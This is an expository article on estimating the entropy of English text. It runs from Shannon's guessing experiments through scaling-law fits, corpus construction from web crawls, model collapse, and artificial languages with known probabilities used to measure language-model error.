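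The reader sees the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next letter until they get it right, while the experimenter records the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the reader got 79 right on the first guess. In a simpler version with one guess per letter, a reader got 89 of 129 right. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

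For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 passages of fifteen letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. This gave him 100 results for each number of known letters from 0 to 14. The reader could consult a dictionary and tables of common letters and words. In a further test the reader knew 100 letters. Correct first guesses rose from 36 in 100 with two letters known to 60 with fourteen, and to 80 with a hundred. (Guessing backwards from the end of a passage was only slightly less successful.)

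### From guesses to bits

Suppose we replace each letter of the text with the number of guesses it took. Shannon imagines that the reader has an identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin can recover the text from the numbers alone by making the given number of guesses at each letter. The list of numbers therefore contains the same information as the text, so the two have the same entropy.

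Let qᵢ be the share of letters that took i guesses, and F the uncertainty about the next letter given the letters already known. Then

F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The right side is the entropy of the guess numbers if we ignore the preceding text. Taking that text into account can only reduce the entropy, so F cannot be larger. This holds for any reader, however bad, as long as the twin makes the same guesses.

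With 100 letters known, the first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases and the second in 7. Shannon smoothed the small numbers for later guesses before using them. Suppose we instead spread the remaining 13 cases evenly over the third to tenth guesses. The first guess then contributes 0.26 bits, the second 0.27 and the rest 0.77. The total of 1.3 bits per letter matches Shannon's upper bound.

The lower bound requires an ideal reader, who always guesses the most probable letter first, the second most probable next, and so on. Shannon worked out the least uncertainty that could produce the observed numbers of guesses:

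F ≥ Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i

The formula treats every position in the text as a choice among some number of equally likely letters. In our example, the next letter would be certain at 73% of positions, one of two equally likely letters at 10.75%, and one of ten at 16.25%. An ideal reader would then need one guess in 80% of cases and two in 7%, as observed. The average uncertainty is 0.1075 × 1 + 0.1625 × 3.32 = 0.65 bits, and Shannon's own smoothing gave 0.6.

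Real contexts usually have one likely letter and several less likely ones. We can still describe such a distribution as a choice between groups of letters, followed by an even choice within the group. Learning which group came up could only reduce our uncertainty. The formula counts the uncertainty that remains within groups, so its value can't exceed the total uncertainty.

But human readers are not ideal, as Shannon acknowledged. He wrote that, by his rough calculations, the slack in the formula more than made up for this. The results also contain sampling error. In theory both bounds can only fall as the reader learns more letters, yet the upper bound rose from 2.2 bits with five known letters to 2.8 with six. The range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits is best read as a good indication from one book.

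### Why a loss gives only an upper bound

A language model plays a similar game, but it gives a probability for every possible next token instead of a series of guesses. Since the KL divergence is never negative, any model's average loss on new text is an upper bound on the entropy. (On text that it memorised during training, a model can of course do better.)

A model's loss gives no corresponding lower bound on the entropy, because a model can fail to predict something that is perfectly predictable. For example, a model that doesn't recognise the digits of π will do no better than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per digit, while a program that computes π has a loss of zero on them. If every model we train has a loss of at least 0.8 bits per character, the entropy could be 0.8 bits or much lower. Shannon obtained a lower bound only by assuming that his reader was nearly ideal.

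### The constant in the scaling law

It might be possible to find the entropy by studying how the loss falls as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. The term with N is the extra loss from a network of limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training on a sample of the data. Both approach zero as N and D grow, leaving only E. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". If so, E is the H(P) in the identity for the loss, and the other two terms add up to the KL divergence. This reading is still common. It appears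 in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) and in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure, and got a different answer from the same formula:

| Fit | E (nats per token) | A | α | B | β |
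|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. The original team has confirmed this. Stopping early also explains why the reported confidence intervals for the scaling exponents were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again by another method and found a similarly wide interval. The main practical finding, that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion, held in both checks.

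The refit changes the estimate of how close a model is to its target. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of this size, the first fit gives a loss of 1.92 nats per token and the second gives 1.97. These losses are nearly the same, but the part above E, which is the estimated KL divergence, falls by almost a third, from 0.23 nats in the first fit to 0.16 in the second.

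To compare E with Shannon's bounds, we have to convert it from nats per token to bits per character. A nat, a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equals 1.443 bits, so we multiply E by 1.443 and divide by the average number of characters per token. That average depends on the tokenizer and the text. For three recent tokenizers, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, report about 3.9 characters per token on poetry and 4.7 to 4.8 on web pages.

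| Fit | Bits per token | At 4 characters per token | At 4.8 characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.44 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.62 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The choice of conversion factor affects the results more than the refit does. The results lie near or below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6, but they don't contradict it, because Shannon used a biography without punctuation, while Hoffmann and colleagues trained on MassiveText, a collection that includes web pages, books and computer code. A different collection would have a different E, and so would a different tokenizer on the same text, because longer tokens carry more bits each.

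E is also an extrapolation, since no one can train an infinitely large model on infinitely many tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues give their E a standard error of 0.03, but this assumes that the formula still holds in that infinite limit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on models larger than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap in computing power between the two groups grew.

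*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, for parameter values that fit at least as well as the ones the standard method finds. It then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing in each set. Depending on the set, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much computing they predicted a given loss would require. Part of this difference arose because the standard method optimised poorly. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. If the curves diverge that much at 300 times the computing, the data can hardly determine what loss they would approach with unlimited computing.

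Even a perfect extrapolation would not give the exact entropy of text, because a network predicts each token from a limited number of earlier ones. The fitted E therefore includes any uncertainty that a longer context could remove, since even an infinitely large network would still have it.

### Newer estimates of the entropy

Shannon thought that the entropy stopped falling after about 100 letters of context. Scheibner and colleagues checked this with four models of one to eight billion parameters. On web pages, the loss at 100 characters of context was within Shannon's bounds, but it kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. One reason is that more and more tokens became almost certain as the context grew. The researchers consider their results consistent with an old conjecture by the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg that the entropy per character eventually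 falls to zero.

That would be a strange conclusion, since it implies that a long enough text stops producing anything new. The experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers left out all web pages shorter than 4,096 tokens, and long pages may well contain more lists and repeated phrases than ordinary prose. The loss for poetry was much higher and did seem to level off. The researchers also warn that differences between kinds of text could reflect what was in the models' training data.

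The models' uncertainty doesn't show whether they are near the lowest possible loss either. For three of the four models, the average uncertainty in their predictions was close to their loss at long contexts. A perfect model would show this agreement, but so would a forecaster who gives the long-run chance of rain every morning.

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of a larger model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, on 925 stories from Reddit. The loss was 2.56 nats per token, or 3.69 bits. The researchers' rule of thumb is three to four characters per token, which gives 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. They found lower values for children's stories and higher ones for poetry.

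*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates entropy without a language model. It counts which letters follow which strings in a text, groups strings with similar continuations, and computes the entropy from the groups. With Shannon's 27 symbols, this gives 0.77 bits per character for books from Project Gutenberg and 0.74 for prose written by GPT-5. The method ignores rare strings, which probably makes the text look more predictable than it is. It also doesn't test its predictions on new text, so the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the entropy.

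| Estimate | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 100 letters known | One biography | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| E from the two scaling-law fits | MassiveText | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reddit stories | 0.9 to 1.2 (upper bound) |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | Project Gutenberg books | 0.77 |

Shannon's figure of about one bit has held up well for ordinary prose. None of these results comes from the strongest models of 2026, whose developers rarely publish a loss on ordinary text. Better models can lower the upper bound, so the true value could be well below one bit.

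### People against models

Shannon used human readers to approximate an ideal predictor because nothing better was available. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested how well people predict the next token, the task that language models train on. They recruited 60 people, some from their own laboratory and some from a Facebook group, and paid them $30 an hour. Each player guessed a random passage from a collection of web pages one token at a time, seeing the correct token after each guess.

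The players were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same collection. GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, did better than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

This is lower than the 80% that Shannon's reader achieved, but tokens are longer than letters. Someone who gets each letter right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, would get four or five in a row right a little more than a third of the time. Shannon's reader also had the advantages of a dictionary and text from a single well-edited book.

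Players may make some of their errors because people don't naturally divide words the way a tokenizer does. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that are whole words, the gap between people and models shrank a lot. They could not tell how much of the change came from removing unfamiliar tokens, because the filter also removes many rare names, which models are good at predicting.

The share of correct first guesses also ignores most of what a model predicts. Estimating a loss for people requires the probability they give to the correct token, but nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. The researchers therefore asked 54 people to compare two tokens at a time, the real continuation and one from the smallest GPT-2 model. Players judged how likely a given token was to be the real one, choosing from eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%.

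In principle, such comparisons are enough to calculate the probability a player gives the correct token. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and a player thinks the correct one is three times as likely as the second and six times as likely as the third. The player's probability for the correct token is then 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/6), or two thirds. A real vocabulary would require far too many questions, so the researchers asked about a sample of likely tokens and corrected for how they had chosen the sample. They also adjusted the scoring so that players gained nothing by working out which token GPT-2 would write.

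People did worse than the smallest GPT-2 in this test too, but the result is less convincing than the first one. It rests on only 120 positions in the text and assumes that all players share the same probabilities. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand, and people who express their confidence badly get a worse log loss even if they have a good sense of the language. The first experiment has none of these problems.

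### One writer or many

People predict text less well than GPT-2, even though most of them write more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give the right probability to all of them. Predicting web pages also takes very broad knowledge that few writers need, such as product names and football results.

We can make the difference precise with Shannon's idea of a mixed source. Let a stand for a writer, s for the text so far and w for the next word. Then

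Pr(w | s) = Σ Pr(a | s) × Pr(w | a, s)

where the sum runs over all writers. Someone who writes a letter supplies Pr(w | a, s) for one value of a. A predictor of web text needs this term for everybody, and it also needs Pr(a | s), the probability that a given person is the one writing.

Suppose 20% of writers always spell "colour" with a "u" and the other 80% always leave it out. A British writer who predicted other people's text from personal habit would give "color" zero probability, and the loss would be infinite whenever it appeared. A good predictor gives "color" a probability of 0.8 and has an average loss of 0.72 bits the first time the word appears. After that, it can predict the spelling with certainty, so its loss is zero. A predictor that gave "color" 0.8 every time would lose 0.72 bits on average at each occurrence. Training therefore rewards a model for using earlier text to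 infer what kind of person is writing.

When such a model writes, it samples from the same mixture of writers, including the careless ones. It uses "colour" in one text out of five and then keeps to that spelling, as the writers it learned from do. A low loss alone doesn't guarantee good samples, however, and predicting text better than Shannon's reader doesn't make the model a better writer than that reader. A perfect model of one person would have an even lower loss on that person's text, because it would never have to infer who was writing.

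## A web crawl as a stand-in for all plausible text

Which writers a model learns to predict, and in what proportions, depends on its training corpus. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has copied public web pages since 2008. Developers discard most of these pages and reweight the rest, so they partly design the corpus distribution C.

### From 252.6 billion pages to a training mix

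For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took 104 crawls that ended by December 2024. Together these hold 252.6 billion pages, counting a page again each time the crawler revisited it. A program first extracts the text from each page's HTML code. The choice of program matters. *DataComp-LM* compared three ways of extracting text, and *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that two of them raised benchmark scores by at least 2.5 points over the third. The text then goes through these steps:

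| Step | Share removed | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of addresses | 0.9% of all pages | Listed spam and adult sites drop to zero |
| Length limits | 40.4% of all pages | Very short and very long pages drop to zero |
| Symbol limits | 22.1% of all pages | Pages with many symbols or few letters drop to zero |
| Repetition within a page | 12.5% of all pages | Very repetitive pages drop to zero |
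| Cleaning of single lines | 2.8% of all pages | Pages with common spam phrases drop to zero |
| Language filter | 2.4% of all pages | Pages without English drop to zero |
| Sentence-level rules | 3.7% of all pages | Pages that break the rules drop to zero |
| Exact copies | 67% of the pages left | A text counts once, however many pages carry it |
| Near copies | 23% of the pages left | The newest version replaces the others |
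| Repeated passages | 14% of the text left | Headers, footers and other boilerplate lose weight |
| Quality score | Lowest 40% in each topic | The best pages count up to seven times |

The first seven steps left 38.7 billion pages, about 15% of the original number. Removing the rest made each remaining page about 6.5 times as probable, so the relative probabilities of the remaining pages did not change.

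The share for the language filter is low, probably because the limits on length and symbols had already removed most pages in other languages, even though those limits don't mention language. Ettinger and colleagues ran the language filter near the end because it is slow. *FineWeb2* (2025) and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) ran similar tests early, and about 60% of documents failed in the first and about half in the second.

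Removing copies changes how probable each text is. Suppose a privacy notice appears on 1,000 sites and a teacher's explanation of the tides on only one. The notice is 1,000 times as probable as the explanation in the original crawl, but equally probable once the copies are removed. If the notice then scores in the lowest 40% for quality and the explanation in the top 5%, the notice's probability drops to zero and the explanation may count seven times.

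Other corpora treat copies differently. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 crawls. Its developers removed copies only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years can appear dozens of times. According to *Gaperon* (2025), removing near copies across all crawls cut a similarly filtered corpus by 80%.

A small classifier, trained on examples of good and ordinary text, assigns the quality score. Three of the four collections of good examples (OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat) consist largely of chatbot output. The fourth, ELI5, contains simple explanations that people wrote on Reddit. The ordinary examples are random web pages. A high score therefore means that a page looks more like a helpful answer than like the average web page.

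The last step sets the mixing weights. The developers trained many small models, each on a different mixture of topics and sources, and measured their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They used these results to predict which mixture would give the lowest loss. Code went from 1.5% of the available tokens to 6.9% of the training mix, and mathematical web pages went from 0.4% to 2.6%. Ordinary web pages fell from 87% to 76%, with a shift towards science and software. When the developers optimized for general questions, mathematics or code alone, they got a different mixture each time.

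The training mix drew on 3.15 billion distinct web pages, or one for every 80 in the crawls. These pages are a sample from a distribution that the developers designed to produce good benchmark scores, and it may be quite different from human writing in general.

It is hard to see what a neutral choice of text would be. *OPEN-1B* (2026) weighted its four sources by size on disk, but those sizes depend on how other people had filtered the sources. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, keeps only 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that the FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on ratings by a Llama model. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier corpus for the Olmo models, calls the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological".

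### What a crawl leaves out

A crawler can copy only what it can reach. Sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented in Common Crawl, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Private letters and messages are almost entirely absent, and so is speech, apart from transcripts, although most people speak far more than they write. Filters remove still more text. The multilingual corpus in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) excludes pages whose owners refuse crawlers, as well as any text under 500 characters, which rules out many notes and replies.

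Most languages are missing too. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 36% of the pages with enough text in the August 2026 crawl were purely in English. But Olmo 3's filter keeps only pages that contain English, and the filter for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) keeps only English and Chinese. Many smaller languages have so few web pages that a looser filter would hardly help.

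Nor does any corpus contain the texts that nobody happened to write, which still have positive probability if P reflects counterfactual frequency or acceptability.

### What novels contribute

Olmo 3's training mix has no separate source for novels, though many earlier corpora did. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, tested what difference novels make. They used BERT, a Google model from 2018 that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. One version trained on two billion words of Wikipedia. The other trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of self-published novels. Roland and So then tested both on articles and novels that they had held back, with losses in nats per word:

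| Training text | Correct on Wikipedia | Loss on Wikipedia | Correct on novels | Loss on novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 65% | 1.72 | 54% | 2.38 |
| Wikipedia and novels | 63% | 1.88 | 66% | 1.66 |

The novels lowered the loss by 1.03 bits per word on fiction and raised it by 0.23 bits per word on Wikipedia. Which model is closer to P therefore depends on how much of P is fiction. With these losses, the two models are equally close to P if about 18% of the words come from novels.

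Even on Wikipedia, the model with novels in its training data was better at a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "could", "know" and "something". It was worse at names such as "Michelle". Roland and So conclude that fiction helps a model represent people who perceive, talk and make judgements. But the experiment doesn't show that fiction is necessary for this. Web forums are also full of "you" and "could", and a model trained with 500 million words of forum posts instead might have improved on the same words.

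The researchers also generated about fifty sentences by repeatedly hiding a random word and having the model fill it in. The Wikipedia model wrote about elections, birds' nests and chart positions. About three quarters of the other model's sentences contained dialogue or a character's thoughts or actions, although only a quarter of its training words came from novels. Novels tend to have shorter sentences, which would explain part of the difference. The sampling method is also indirect, so the result is weak evidence that the model writes too much fiction.

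### Copying and generalising

A model can fit a finite corpus by memorizing its texts or by learning patterns that also hold in other texts, such as grammar or the usual structure of a news report. Only learning these patterns lowers the loss on held-out text.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn. For example, if each token is chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, a model that has stored nothing has a loss of 11 bits per token, and any lower loss on the training data must come from storage. As the dataset grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text also memorised until they were full, then began to generalise, and the amount they had memorised about particular texts fell.

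Other methods give different capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits for random labels.

Even at the highest of these figures, a model could store only a small part of a modern corpus. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters could store 115 billion bits. Its corpus has 5.9 trillion tokens, which carry about 15 trillion bits at about 2.5 bits per token, as in the scaling-law estimates of entropy. The model could therefore store less than 1% of its corpus, even if it used its whole capacity to do so, and has to generalise for the rest. This calculation extrapolates from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Still, 1% of the corpus is roughly as much text as several hundred thousand books.

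A model's capacity only limits how much it can copy. Some copying is correct, since people also quote prayers and reprint licences, and a perfect sampler would do so just as often. But according to figures from Merrill and colleagues, Pythia-12B repeated ten-token strings from the Pile more than three times as often as people did. We can fairly call such a model a sampler of plausible text that nobody has written, but it gives too much probability to some of its training texts.

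*DataComp-LM* reports that removing duplicates reduces memorisation. After removing duplicates, Olmo 3's developers repeated their best pages up to seven times, which may bring back some of the memorisation.

### Machine-written text in the corpus

Part of C now comes from earlier language models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a model had written or edited. They estimate that this share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, when it would have been about 11%.

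They ran automatic detectors of machine-written text on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and then corrected for the detectors' errors. They used pages from before 2022, when the web had hardly any machine-written text, to measure how often the detectors flag human writing, and collections of known machine-written text to measure how often the detectors miss it. In one of these collections, the main detector caught only 72% of the fully machine-written English texts.

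In the Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages from July 2026, much lower than the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for purely English pages a month later. Both teams used the same open detector, but the 10% is the raw share of flagged pages. If the detector catches 72% of AI-written pages, correcting for those it missed would raise the share to about 14%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different detection thresholds and page selections, since Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text. The share of AI-written pages is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, though both studies find that it is growing steadily.

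New pages contain more machine-written text than old ones. Pew Research Center reports a share of 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. The share also varies by type of site, and Visokay and colleagues estimate about 6% for .edu and .gov addresses and 30% for .com addresses. A developer's filters can therefore raise or lower the share that ends up in a corpus, and a quality classifier trained on chatbot output may well raise it.

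Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. Sources that Olmo 3's developers label as synthetic supply 57.5% of the 100 billion tokens for its second stage of training. For example, the developers used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and Qwen3 to rewrite mathematical web pages. The 57.5% figure comes from their records, not from a detector of machine-written text. The synthetic tokens are only about 1% of the total for the first two stages, but they come late in training.

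### Training on a model's own samples

If models train on their own output, rare texts tend to disappear. In the toy model of rain and snow, the corpus of ten texts contained "rain fell" four times, "snow fell" three times, and three other texts once each. Suppose a model learns these frequencies, so that Q = C. We draw ten texts from it, use them as the next corpus, and repeat.

Each of the three rare texts has a probability of 0.1, so the chance that none of the ten draws produces it is 0.9^10, or 35%. Once a text is missing from a corpus, its probability is zero in every later generation. Eventually only one text survives. A larger corpus doesn't protect texts that occur only once. With N texts, the chance of losing such a text in one round is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 37% as N grows.

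We can measure variety as the probability V that two random draws from the corpus are different texts. At the start

V = 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 3 × 0.1²) = 0.72

and each round multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 here. After ten rounds, V is down to 0.25 on average.

This process is known as model collapse. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) describes it as an erosion of the distribution's tails that drives a model towards states it can't leave. But *SynthSentry* (2026) cites earlier work in which the tail was cut off rather than thinned evenly.

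Unlike the toy model, neural networks give positive probability to texts outside their corpus, so a lost text can come back. But they also have errors other than the random loss of samples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two: the network may be unable to represent the distribution exactly, and training may not find the best fit. Networks also underestimate the probability of rare texts in controlled tests, and post-training reduces variety further.

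The usual reply is that developers don't replace human text with model output but mix the two. We can add this to the example by drawing some texts afresh from the original distribution, which stands for human writing. Another option is to keep every earlier corpus and add ten new samples each time. The table gives the expected value of V:

| New corpus in each round | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
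|---|---|---|---|
| Model samples only | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 10% fresh human text on average | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 50% fresh human text on average | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| All earlier texts and ten model samples | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Even 10% human text stops the decline, though variety settles at a lower level. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* also reports that collapse is inevitable without human data and that training stays stable when the share of human data is high enough. A thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), argues that as little as 1% makes a qualitative difference.

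Other papers report less encouraging results. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result for linear regression in which keeping all earlier data prevents the error from growing without limit. It also cites an argument that this only delays collapse and a finding that collapse persists in mixed data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes similarly mixed results, including cases where a small share of synthetic data did significant harm.

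Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as collapse. In our example, mixing in human text prevents collapse if that means losing nearly all variety, but it may not be enough if collapse means doing worse than a model trained only on human text. With 10% human text, V settles at 0.45, while ten fresh human texts would give 0.65 every time.

Complete replacement is unlikely, because Common Crawl keeps its old crawls and developers can go on using them. But the old crawls contain nothing about later events, so the supply of human text about those events depends on how much people still write.

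## Artificial languages with known probabilities

P is unknown for human text, so nobody can tell how much of a model's loss is due to the model's error. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the source themselves. They can then subtract the source's entropy from the loss, or compare the true probability of any text with the model's estimate.

### A source made from GPT-2

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated its output at temperature 0.85 as an artificial language. The sentences look roughly like English, with mistakes such as "her husband, elizabeth bailey". The chain rule gives the exact probability of each sentence.

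The researchers then trained new networks on a million sentences from this source. They drew 500,000 fresh sentences for testing and computed for each one

error(x) = log Q(x) − log P(x)

A negative error means that the new network underestimates the sentence's probability. The networks underestimated most of the test sentences, with larger errors for rarer sentences. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average error over samples from P equals −KL(P‖Q), which is negative for every imperfect model. The larger errors on rare sentences are more informative. Rare sentences tend to be long, and errors add up over tokens, but the errors on long sentences were larger than their length alone would predict.

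After about five passes through the training data, the medium GPT-2 gave nearly correct probabilities to its training sentences but still underestimated those of the test sentences. To see whether more data would help, LeBrun and colleagues drew 500,000 new sentences in each of 60 rounds, or 30 million in all. The error fell at first and then levelled off for most sentences.

Perplexity gives a rough idea of the size of the error. It is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token, so a perplexity of 25 means that the next token is as hard to predict as a choice among 25 equally likely ones. (The LSTM in the table is an older type of network that reads one token at a time.)

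| Network | Training sentences | Perplexity on new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 million | 36.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1 million | 25.4 |
| LSTM | 30 million | 35.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 30 million | 21.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 30 million | 21.3 |

No model can have a lower average perplexity than the source, so the source's perplexity is at most about 21.3. The medium GPT-2 trained on a million sentences therefore loses at least log₂(25.4/21.3), or 0.25 bits, per token relative to the source. Over a twenty-token sentence, this comes to at least five bits, so the network assigns a typical sentence about a thirtieth of its true probability, or less. The conversion is approximate because the perplexities are averages over sentences.

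To find where the missing probability went, the researchers damaged each test sentence in up to 30 steps, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token at each step, and scored all 15 million results. The network estimated the probability of slightly damaged sentences well, but overestimated the probability of badly damaged sentences and random strings of tokens. This fits the earlier observation that the training loss only weakly discourages a model from giving probability to gibberish.

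Errors were larger for sources with lower temperatures, which concentrate probability on fewer sentences. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that networks spread probability too evenly. But their largest training set held at most 3.8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the Olmo 3 corpus, so the results don't show how large the error is in current models. The source was also a network of the same type as most of the models, which should make it easier to match than English.

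### Finding where the error lies

Later studies use simpler sources. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) generated 225 random automata, machines that write a symbol each time they move from one state to another. It trained models on 20,000 strings from each machine and subtracted the machine's known entropy from the loss to get the KL divergence.

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) divides this divergence among the states of the machine. If the symbols written so far determine the state q, then

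KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pr(s) × KL(P(· | q) ‖ Q(· | s))

where the sum runs over all beginnings s, and q is the state that s leads to. Grouping the terms by state shows how much each one contributes. A state that the machine rarely visits contributes little, even if the model predicts badly there.

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to grammars in which phrases can contain phrases of the same kind. If each phrase directly contains r others of its kind on average, a text that starts with one such phrase contains an average of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) in total, which is 2 for r = 0.5 and 10 for r = 0.9. An error in modelling the phrase counts once for each occurrence, so the total error grows without limit as r approaches 1. The small transformers in this study handled long beginnings but not deeply nested ones. Deep nesting was rare in the source and hardly affected the average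 loss.

### What an optimal reader believes

A reader can tell from the text which state these automata are in, but with a hidden Markov model the reader may only be able to assign a probability to each state.

Suppose a machine has two hidden states. In state 1 it writes "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2. In state 2 these probabilities are reversed. After each symbol, the machine switches to the other state with probability 0.1. Let r be the reader's probability that the machine is in state 1, which is 0.5 at the start. The next symbol is "a" with probability

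0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r

When an "a" appears, Bayes' rule gives u = 0.8r/(0.2 + 0.6r) for the probability that the machine was in state 1 when it wrote the letter. For a "b", u = 0.2r/(0.8 − 0.6r). The machine may then have switched states, so the new value of r is 0.9u + 0.1(1 − u) = 0.1 + 0.8u. After a first "a", u is 0.8 and r becomes 0.74.

| Text so far | Belief in state 1 | Next symbol is "a" | Next symbol is "b" |
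|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| a | 0.740 | 0.644 | 0.356 |
| aa | 0.835 | 0.701 | 0.299 |
| aab | 0.547 | 0.528 | 0.472 |
| aaba | 0.763 | 0.658 | 0.342 |

A predictor that used only the last symbol would give "a" a probability of 0.644 after every "a". The correct probability is 0.701 after "aa" and 0.540 after "ba". The belief r summarizes everything in the earlier text that helps predict what follows.

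Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on the output of a machine with three hidden states and three symbols. They then looked inside the transformer for an optimal reader's beliefs, meaning the probabilities such a reader would assign to the three states. At each position in a text, the network holds 64 numbers, called the residual stream, which its layers update in turn. The researchers used linear regression to estimate the beliefs from weighted sums of these numbers. Plotted on a triangle, the optimal beliefs form a fractal, and the estimates reproduced it closely. When the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to other texts, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

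For this machine, as in the two-state example, the belief and the next-symbol probabilities determine each other. In other machines, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol probabilities. Shai and colleagues describe one that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the reader can't tell whether the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit is 0 with probability one half after either pair, but the digit after it is certainly 0 if the reader saw "01" and is 1 with probability three quarters if the reader saw "10".

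To test whether networks keep such distinctions, the researchers trained a transformer on the output of a machine that writes two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. An optimal reader of this output can have 36 different beliefs. The distances between the network's internal representations closely followed the distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed the distances between next-symbol probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all layers, presumably because the final layer needs only enough information to predict the next symbol. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) attributes such patterns to a constrained version of the belief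 update that attention can carry out.

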